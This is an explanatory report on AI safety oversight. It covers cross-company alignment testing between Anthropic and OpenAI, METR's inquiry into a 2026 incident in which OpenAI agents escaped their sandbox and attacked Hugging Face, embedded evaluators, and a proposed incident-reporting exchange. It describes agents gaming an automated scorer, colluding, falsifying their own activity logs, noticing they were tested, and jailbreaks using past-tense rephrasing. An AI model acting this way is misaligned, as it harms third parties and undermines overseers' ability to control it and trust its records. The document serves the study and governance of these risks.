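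OpenAI tested each model's resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, the grader marked Opus 4 as failing because it gave a list of lawful screening criteria to a landlord who wanted a polite way to turn away families and people with disabilities. The staff did find one real weakness in both Claude models, which refused many harmful requests but answered some of them once the tester rephrased them as questions about the past.

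OpenAI also tested for *scheming*, which here meant breaking a rule and then lying about it. It used 13 simulated jobs it had built with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times. In one, an agent could obtain a powerful tool only by promising never to use it, and the testers watched whether it kept the promise when the stakes rose. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall. Some models' reasoning included statements that they might be in a test, which makes their good behavior less reassuring.

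### Settings that favored one side

Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better and had built its tests with them in mind. These factors did not all affect the results in the same direction.

| Setting | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wrote tool requests as plain text, in a format built for Claude | Harder for OpenAI's models; GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of conversations |
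| Anthropic did not preserve hidden reasoning between turns | May have weakened o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems | May have missed problems specific to OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI replayed attacks that people had found on its own models | Easier for Claude, because nobody had tailored the attacks to it |
| OpenAI's grader misread tactful refusals | Understated Claude's resistance more than that of OpenAI's models |
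| OpenAI left out developer messages, an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks | Lowered its own models' scores in a test of keeping to a tutor's rules |

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* acknowledges that Anthropic's heavy use of Claude as a judge is another possible source of bias. Hiding the models' names helps only partly, because Claude may still score answers in its own style higher.

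These problems matter more for some findings than for others. A format that confuses a model about its tools can easily distort a sabotage score, but it can't explain why GPT-4.1 gave detailed instructions for a terrorist attack. Both companies also said that their artificial scenarios did not show how often such behavior would occur in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is still very difficult to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings they use.

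### What the companies learned and what they changed

Each company learned how the other's models behaved under pressure and how the other tested for problems. Learning about the other's tests may have been more valuable. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as scenarios outside OpenAI's usual priorities. Anthropic wrote that testing OpenAI's models had shown it many ways to improve its own tests.

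The tests left much hidden because an API returns only a model's output. Anthropic could see that o3 resisted misuse better than GPT-4.1, but not which part of o3's training explained the difference. Neither company learned how the other protects its model weights. The tests also didn't show how either company decides whether to release a model after a bad result, because customers were already using all six models.

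It is hard to show that the exercise made any model safer, because neither company traced a particular change to the other's findings. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, and said that it was less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exercise and reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. It had also changed its system prompts to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results generally matched its existing research priorities, which suggests that they mostly confirmed its plans.

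### The dispute over access to Claude

In August 2025, after the tests but before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says that OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by having programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. The companies still published their reports.

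The tests show how difficult it is to give a competitor access for only one purpose. Someone who sends Claude a thousand programming tasks to look for sabotage also learns how well it programs. A use restriction would be hard to enforce here too, because Anthropic can see the requests but not what OpenAI's engineers do with the answers.

### Attempts to repeat it

Nicholas Carlini, then a safety researcher at Anthropic, hoped in 2025 that mutual testing would become a regular practice. According to iAfrica, the companies also hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would adopt something similar.

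The next known proposal came a year later, in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the same two companies had come close to an agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a legally binding agreement under which the companies would give each other API access to their commercial models and promise not to retain data from the tests. Rai added that they were still negotiating and that the details could change.

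The promise about data would make distillation harder. It could also prevent a tester from rechecking an old conversation when the other company disputed a finding, depending on how the contract defined data. Like the 2025 exercise, the proposal covered only models already on sale, so a dangerous flaw could reach customers before the rival had a chance to find it.

Anthropic never expected such exercises to become a large part of its testing. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercises take a lot of organizing and require skill with unfamiliar models, and that publishing test materials would reach more developers. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models in simulated conversations, and has used it to look for further failures of the kind it found in its blackmail scenarios.

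A company can also test its rivals' public models without an agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 Anthropic released a study of 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab later tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. Such testing covers more companies than a mutual exchange, but the tester can't count on rivals to relax their filters or test its models in return.

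Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much testing still took place within the companies that build the models.

### What a neutral host could add

A neutral host could run the same tests on every model, present tasks in the format each model was trained to use, and choose graders that no competitor had built. This would make comparisons between companies more meaningful by removing several of the distortions in the 2025 results. Gray Swan, a testing startup, already publishes such comparisons. It measured *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, citing TechCrunch, gives rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

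A host could also test models from companies that never volunteered. FAR.AI tested whether newer models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and described the results in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with only 35 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did well, had taken part in the mutual tests, but three models are too few to show that those tests made the difference. The two companies may also have been responding to FAR.AI's own earlier results, published in August 2025.

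Developers may give a third-party host access to models that they would not show a competitor. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, examined a preview version of Opus 4.5, whereas OpenAI had tested only publicly available Claude models. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals.

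A competitor has some advantages as a tester. It has its own unpublished tests and experience of training similar models, and it doesn't depend on the other company for fees. NPR describes the relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided. OpenAI and Anthropic were on more equal terms, though each knew the other would soon publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged both to be polite.

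## Outside investigators and evaluators inside AI companies

Investigators who work on a company's premises can read internal records and question staff, which a rival testing through an API cannot do. The best-documented investigation of this kind followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI published its first statement on July 21. Eight days later, OpenAI (2026) added that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research would assess the models' behavior. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check its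 account of the intrusion.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also set the investigation period, June 26 to July 13.

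The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had chosen the data, it invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Allowing for overlap, they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, along with the contents of a message board the agents had used. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

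Until the third visit, the investigators thought a label that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. The extra visits allowed them to learn that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. They also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch it lying but is not confident that it would have.

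The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, but the only successes the investigators found were small experiments.

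The main findings about numbers and sequence are fairly secure because the investigators estimated that they had just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Their account of the agents' motives is less secure because it depends more on which examples GPT-5.6 Sol chose and how it interpreted them.

### What OpenAI could exclude or remove

METR had published its view of a proper investigation the day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

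OpenAI's inquiry was the narrower one. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The inquiry's dates also excluded some of the agents' activity. Agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the July 13 cutoff. OpenAI said it chose that date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, which is a sensible limit for an inquiry into that attack alone.

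OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. This is useful because readers cannot normally tell whether a deletion concealed a trivial detail or the main finding. But the statement covers only deletions, and the investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that two concerns affected its editing decisions: it needs good relations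 with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

Some readers thought OpenAI had received too much credit for so limited an inquiry. One of them, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, demanded the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after air crashes. The law lets the board insist on evidence, whereas METR had to negotiate for everything it saw.

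### What other companies could learn

Other developers could use the August findings to improve their own tests. The developers of the test OpenAI was running estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. A company could check for impossible tasks before it sets thousands of agents to work on them. It could also watch for agents acting together, store activity logs where the agents cannot access them, and record the exact time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts lacked those times, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

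The causes are less clear. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why the agents took instructions from each other. A rival that trains its agents similarly would want to know whether this explanation was correct, but the question was out of scope.

OpenAI's own report filled some of the gaps. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the attack and was as much a failure of alignment as of security. But METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. Other companies therefore have independent evidence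 of what the agents did, but they depend mostly on OpenAI's account of the causes and remedies.

They also had to wait until August 26 for both reports, more than six weeks after the last attack on Hugging Face. A company running similar tests in the meantime knew from OpenAI's first statement that something had gone wrong, but not that impossible tasks had helped cause it.

### Embedded evaluators

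In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He also proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. An evaluator already in place could notice trouble before an attack and would not need to negotiate access afterward. Amodei compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

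Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for others. Altman called it "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

The right to publish was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. That could be a minor limit or close to a veto, depending on how a contract defines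 "confidential".

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says the team has six members, with office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

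| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, and the evaluator may challenge them publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR has the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

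Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when an issue justifies it. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information that it has defined in advance. This is a large concession compared with OpenAI's power in August to remove anything non-public.

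METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report. The day before the announcement, it had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would matter because employees are less likely to say that managers ignored their warnings if a manager is present.

OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan in October, when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* described the Anthropic arrangement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal requirement would be more durable than the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators but took on no legal duty.

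### One evaluator at several companies

METR works with OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, so it could act as an intermediary. If agents at two companies found ways to communicate outside the permitted channels, each company might blame a quirk of its own systems. An evaluator that saw both cases could recognize a general problem, much as MITRE can when several airlines record warnings on the same runway approach.

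METR has already made one such comparison, a study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. For the study, METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses. METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", meaning they could run without permission in pursuit of their own goals. Any of the companies could have found this weakness in its own systems, but it would not have known that the other three had it too.

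The new arrangement at Anthropic makes comparison harder. Clubic reports that the embedded team works apart from METR's other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters found that companies and evaluators have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. These measures protect trade secrets, but if METR had a similar team at OpenAI, the two teams could find the same flaw without either knowing that the other had found it.

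METR is allowed to publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but the terms described in the press don't cover private warnings to other developers. Those developers might therefore learn of a flaw only when METR publishes it, at the same time as potential attackers.

### Designs for passing on a finding

The simplest remedy is a public summary whose limits the company and the evaluator agree in advance. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that such a summary can draw on non-public evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, the reviewers considered a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence, so that readers who could not check it knew where they were relying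 on METR's judgment. This kind of summary works for settled conclusions but is a poor way to warn about an unfixed weakness.

If a weakness has not been fixed, the evaluator could send a private notice without naming the source, but there are so few companies that recipients could easily guess it. Leaving out the incident would protect the source better. Suppose an evaluator finds that company A's monitoring tool misses messages between agents, and companies B and C use the same tool. The evaluator could ask all its clients, including A, to test whether their tools detect such messages. B would know what to check without knowing whether anything had happened at A. This method suits faults that a company can test for, but it would not work as well for a lesson about training, because the evaluator would have to describe the training method to explain the danger.

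Someone also has to notice when teams at different companies find the same problem. A small coordinating group within the evaluator, separate from the embedded teams, could do this. Each team would send the group a short description of a problem after the host company had checked the text for trade secrets. The group could then compare descriptions from different companies without seeing the underlying files. The host's check would need a deadline and a narrow list of permitted deletions, because otherwise the host could withhold an embarrassing description.

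Severe hazards need a firmer rule. The contract could require the evaluator to tell the host first, then warn those at risk itself if the host has not done so within a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours. The warning would contain only what recipients need to protect themselves. INPO follows a similar sequence for violations of federal rules at nuclear plants. The duty to warn should cover potential victims as well as other developers, since the company under attack in July was Hugging Face.

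A duty to warn may make companies more guarded. If almost any finding could trigger a notice, managers would have a reason to keep evaluators away from unfinished models and recent incidents. Limiting the triggers to a short list, such as an intrusion in progress or a model running outside its developer's control, would reduce this problem. Companies might still refuse the clause, and then only a law could impose the duty.

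### Access, money and conflicts of interest

METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware lists METR's funders as individual donors, philanthropic organizations and public bodies such as UK AISI. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during its six days at OpenAI. That is less than 1 percent of the $71 million, so METR could probably have paid. OpenAI's permission to use the models on such a scale would have been harder to replace. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute, and METR says the inquiry would not have been feasible in the time available without AI help. METR therefore depends on the companies much more for access than for money.

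Evaluators know that a company that dislikes their findings can invite someone else next time. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its previous work with developers as informal and said that third-party evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. Its terms at Anthropic are a clear improvement, but Anthropic still chose METR. A law could set a fixed length for the evaluator's appointment, or have a public body choose the evaluator, so that a critical report would not put future access at risk.

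Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware. Faculty's staff may be excellent testers, but a harsh report from them on Anthropic's safeguards could embarrass Accenture's partner. Critics have compared the problem to conflicts of interest in accounting, where firms have audited companies that were also valuable customers for their other services.

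An evaluator with access to several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### The Federal Trade Commission and an evaluator's files

Regulators can demand confidential information that outside evaluators hold. On September 30, 2026, a source told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading AI organizations, including the nonprofit METR. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* carried the story and added that the investigation had begun before the Hugging Face attack. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and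 Gold, 2026) also named METR.

Two weeks later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Citing Axios, CBS added that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and would later subpoena third-party organizations. The claim that the FTC meant to seek evidence from METR is therefore credible, but it rests on unnamed sources. As of mid-October, the agency had confirmed subpoenas only to Anthropic and OpenAI.

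The FTC could get OpenAI's transcripts from OpenAI, but an evaluator may have other material that the company lacks, such as notes of private interviews and early drafts with blunter conclusions. An evaluator that has worked inside several companies may also have comparisons between them that no single company could provide. Those comparisons make it useful as an intermediary, and they would interest a regulator or a private plaintiff for the same reason.

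Neither a confidentiality contract nor a Traffic Light Protocol label would block a valid subpoena. This gives Anthropic a good reason to keep privileged material away from METR, since showing it to outsiders could weaken its claim to withhold the material in court. It also gives employees a reason to be careful in interviews.

An evaluator can reduce its exposure by keeping fewer records, as long as it sets the deletion schedule in advance and stops deleting once it expects a legal demand. NASA goes further and destroys the names of pilots who send it reports. METR could remove names from its interview notes, but if it also destroyed the evidence, it could not defend a finding that a company later disputed.

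Congress could instead bar regulators from using evaluators' interview notes in enforcement while still letting them obtain the underlying records from the company. The FAA's rule on reports to NASA works roughly this way, but it excludes accidents and crimes. A similar exclusion for serious AI incidents would leave interviews like those METR held at OpenAI unprotected. Without that exclusion, companies might try to keep their most damaging admissions out of an enforcement case by making them to an evaluator.

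## The proposed exchange for AI agent incidents (SAFE)

In an incident exchange, companies investigate their own incidents and send in reports. An exchange can therefore cover many more companies than an embedded evaluator, which can learn only from the few that let it in. Cybersecurity teams have shared warnings in a similar way since the late 1990s, through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs).

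### How an ISAC warns its members

An ISAC usually serves one industry. A presidential directive in 1998 encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set them up, and the financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, opened the following year. Members are mostly companies in the industry, and many centers charge them dues.

Suppose a bank finds that several employees have received an email with a malicious attachment. It sends its center the sender's address, the address of the server the attachment contacts, and the file's *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents. The center's analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if the bank wishes, and pass the details to other members. Some members feed these details straight into their security software, which can block the file before anyone reads the alert.

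This works well because the details identify the attacker and reveal little about the victim. But members can benefit from the warnings without sending any. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but without a further incentive each firm tries to rely on the others' spending and withhold its own information. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing is more valuable where companies sell close substitutes, which would be encouraging for AI. Both results come from mathematical models, though, not records of what ISAC members did.

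A reciprocity rule like the one Kolt and colleagues propose would punish free riders, but it would also leave the free riders' systems exposed, and an intruder might use those systems to reach everyone else's.

### The government's AI center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it would serve power companies and hospitals that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. As of February 2026, it had no timeline.

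Others have called for a federal database of AI incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a policy group, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that companies could investigate a root cause if they saw several incidents together. An alert about one malicious file doesn't show them other incidents.

The most detailed plan for this kind of comparison came from industry. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 organizations in about a week. On August 4, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which invited comments on the alliance's draft for a Shared AI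 Findings Exchange (SAFE).

### What members would report

The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. They could choose whether to join, but members would then agree to report certain incidents. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, by contrast, members decide case by case. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that SAFE members would have to report:

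- An AI system accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

If "operator" means the company running the agent, a company that barely watches its agents may have less to report under the last rule, because it will suspect less. The other two rules do not depend on suspicion, but a company must still notice an incident to report it.

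A company would have to report an incident even if its agent meant no harm or mistook a real server for part of a simulation. According to the draft, such a belief "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it". There was good reason for this rule, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently found that models had attacked real organizations during tests.

Members would also report "certain near misses", according to Axios. An obvious candidate is an agent's failed attempt to use a stolen password on another company's server. But agents may run into blocked connections inside their own test environments thousands of times a day, and analysts could not read a report on each. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and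 voluntary channels. SAFE could, for instance, require a report whenever an agent interacted with an outside system and make other reports voluntary.

After an incident, members would have to preserve the prompts, a record of the agent's steps and tool use, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works only if the agent cannot alter the record, and agents at OpenAI tried to do so in July.

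### One incident, day by day

In a hypothetical incident, a developer is testing whether an agent can break into a set of practice servers. A mistake in the network settings gives the agent internet access, and the agent logs in to a shipping company's server and copies a file of customer addresses. The developer discovers this on a Thursday. To keep the example simple, both companies belong to SAFE and every deadline runs from that Thursday.

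| When | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, or as soon as possible | The developer describes the break-in and preserves the evidence | The shipping company |
| By Sunday (72 hours) | Customers receive notice of a credible exposure of their data | The shipping company's customers |
| By the next Wednesday (four business days) | The developer files an initial confidential report | SAFE |
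| By day 30 | The developer publishes a preliminary factual report, if appropriate | Everyone |
| By day 90 | The developer gives an update on its repairs | Presumably SAFE |

The shipping company would probably have to send the customer notice, because it knows who the customers are. If it were not a member, SAFE could not require it to, though data-breach laws might. Three days is also short if the developer needs two to work out whether the agent copied the file.

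The public report is easier to delay. Its 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a company that expects a lawsuit could cite legal constraints to postpone publication.

Other members would not receive the confidential report. Unless their own systems were affected, they would probably learn of the incident from the public report on day 30, if the developer published one. SAFE's analysts would compare the confidential report with others and look for recurring failures. In this case, they might send members a reference configuration that blocks test agents from the internet by default, a rule for detecting unexpected logins, and a test that the block works. The deadlines in the table apply only to the companies involved, so this guidance could arrive months later.

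OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach gives a rough idea of how much time SAFE might save. Counting from OpenAI's first statement on July 21, the SAFE timetable would have required a public report by August 20, only six days before OpenAI published its own. But SAFE's analysts would have had a confidential report by July 27 and could have warned other companies running similar tests. Much of SAFE's value would therefore depend on whether its analysts sent early warnings or waited until they had finished their guidance.

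### Reporting without legal protection

SAFE would not give companies any new legal protection for reporting. The alliance hopes they will report anyway because sharing threat information is already customary in cybersecurity. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios. But companies that report to an ISAC are usually victims of an attack, while a company reporting to SAFE would be disclosing that its own agent attacked someone else. That is more embarrassing and could be much more expensive.

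TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short commentary, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The shipping company in the example could sue the developer and demand the prompts and records the developer had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish contrasts this with NASA's system, in which pilots who report incidents can avoid some penalties, and expects companies to withhold information.

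The objection is weaker for serious breaches than for near misses. After a serious breach, the victim often finds out anyway, and American courts generally expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit. Most of the evidence would therefore exist without a SAFE report. The report would still add some risk, particularly if the company had to write it before understanding what had happened.

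A near miss is different because people outside the company may never learn of it. If the agent had tried the shipping company's server and failed to log in, the developer could have fixed its network settings and said nothing. Reporting the attempt would create a document that a regulator or plaintiff could later demand, so near-miss reports are the ones a cautious lawyer would be most likely to stop. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, expects them to be the most valuable reports because companies never publish near misses.

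The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might protect a company for sharing some of the technical details, but not from being sued over the break-in itself. SAFE's members could promise not to use each other's reports in lawsuits, but that promise would not bind customers, outside victims or regulators.

Government agencies could join SAFE as "non-controlling observers", so it is important to settle what they would see. Their presence would hardly matter if they saw only the published guidance, but members would write individual reports with an agency in mind if it could read them and penalize the company. This is partly why the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reporting. SAFE would combine the two, since its analysts would learn from reports that members were required to file.

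### Failures without a patch

The usual process for disclosing software flaws depends on somebody being able to fix them. A researcher privately tells the software's maker, the maker releases a patch, and the flaw gets an identification number so that users can check whether they have the affected version. Krell argues that this process doesn't suit AI agents because when an agent uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The agent may also behave differently the next time it gets the same task.

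This is a good argument for an exchange that covers more than software flaws, but it does not apply to every cause of an incident. In the shipping example, the wrong network setting is an ordinary mistake with a simple fix, and other companies can check for it whatever model they use. The Linux Foundation proposes that reviews cover the surrounding tools, monitoring and human decisions as well as the model. Many of the most useful lessons may come from those other parts, because they vary less between companies than the models do.

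A lesson about why the agent used the open route at all is harder to share. SAFE could publish a test that recreates the situation, but one run without misbehavior would prove little. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, a company that runs the test 20 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A shared test would need to specify the number of runs, and companies would have to repeat it after updating their models.

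SAFE would also miss incidents that a company overlooked or chose not to report, though outsiders could report some of them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents a system that lets anyone report a flaw or incident and sends the report to every organization that needs it. In July the system was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports. SAFE could become another recipient, especially since its draft already invites independent researchers to participate.

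### The sponsors' interests

Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had been the victim of such an attack, and the others brought experience in security and software. The companies also had products to sell. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, alliance members released open-source security tools alongside the proposal. Nvidia's included OpenShell, which limits what an agent can access.

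In September Nvidia put OpenShell into a larger package, the Open Agent Safety Platform. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reports that other companies can adapt OpenShell to chips from Arm and Intel, but Nvidia promotes it as especially efficient with its own Vera processor. The package also includes Sentry, a monitor that runs on Nvidia's networking hardware and can stop an agent within milliseconds. If SAFE's analysts recommended stronger limits outside the model, they might well be right, and Nvidia would benefit.

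SAFE could reduce this conflict by recommending functions instead of products. For example, a rule that test agents must have no internet access by default, with a check that any product could pass, would not favor any supplier. The Linux Foundation's description is consistent with this approach. It calls for guidance that organizations can implement and verify themselves, and proposes that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings.

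TinyFish complained in August that reports would go to the alliance instead of an independent body. The alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation the following month, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported on September 2 in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. The foundation is a more neutral host, but who would read the confidential reports matters more. Analysts on loan from security companies would understand the incidents well, but they would learn which organizations might need their employers' products. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would also put two of the five lead drafters under one owner.

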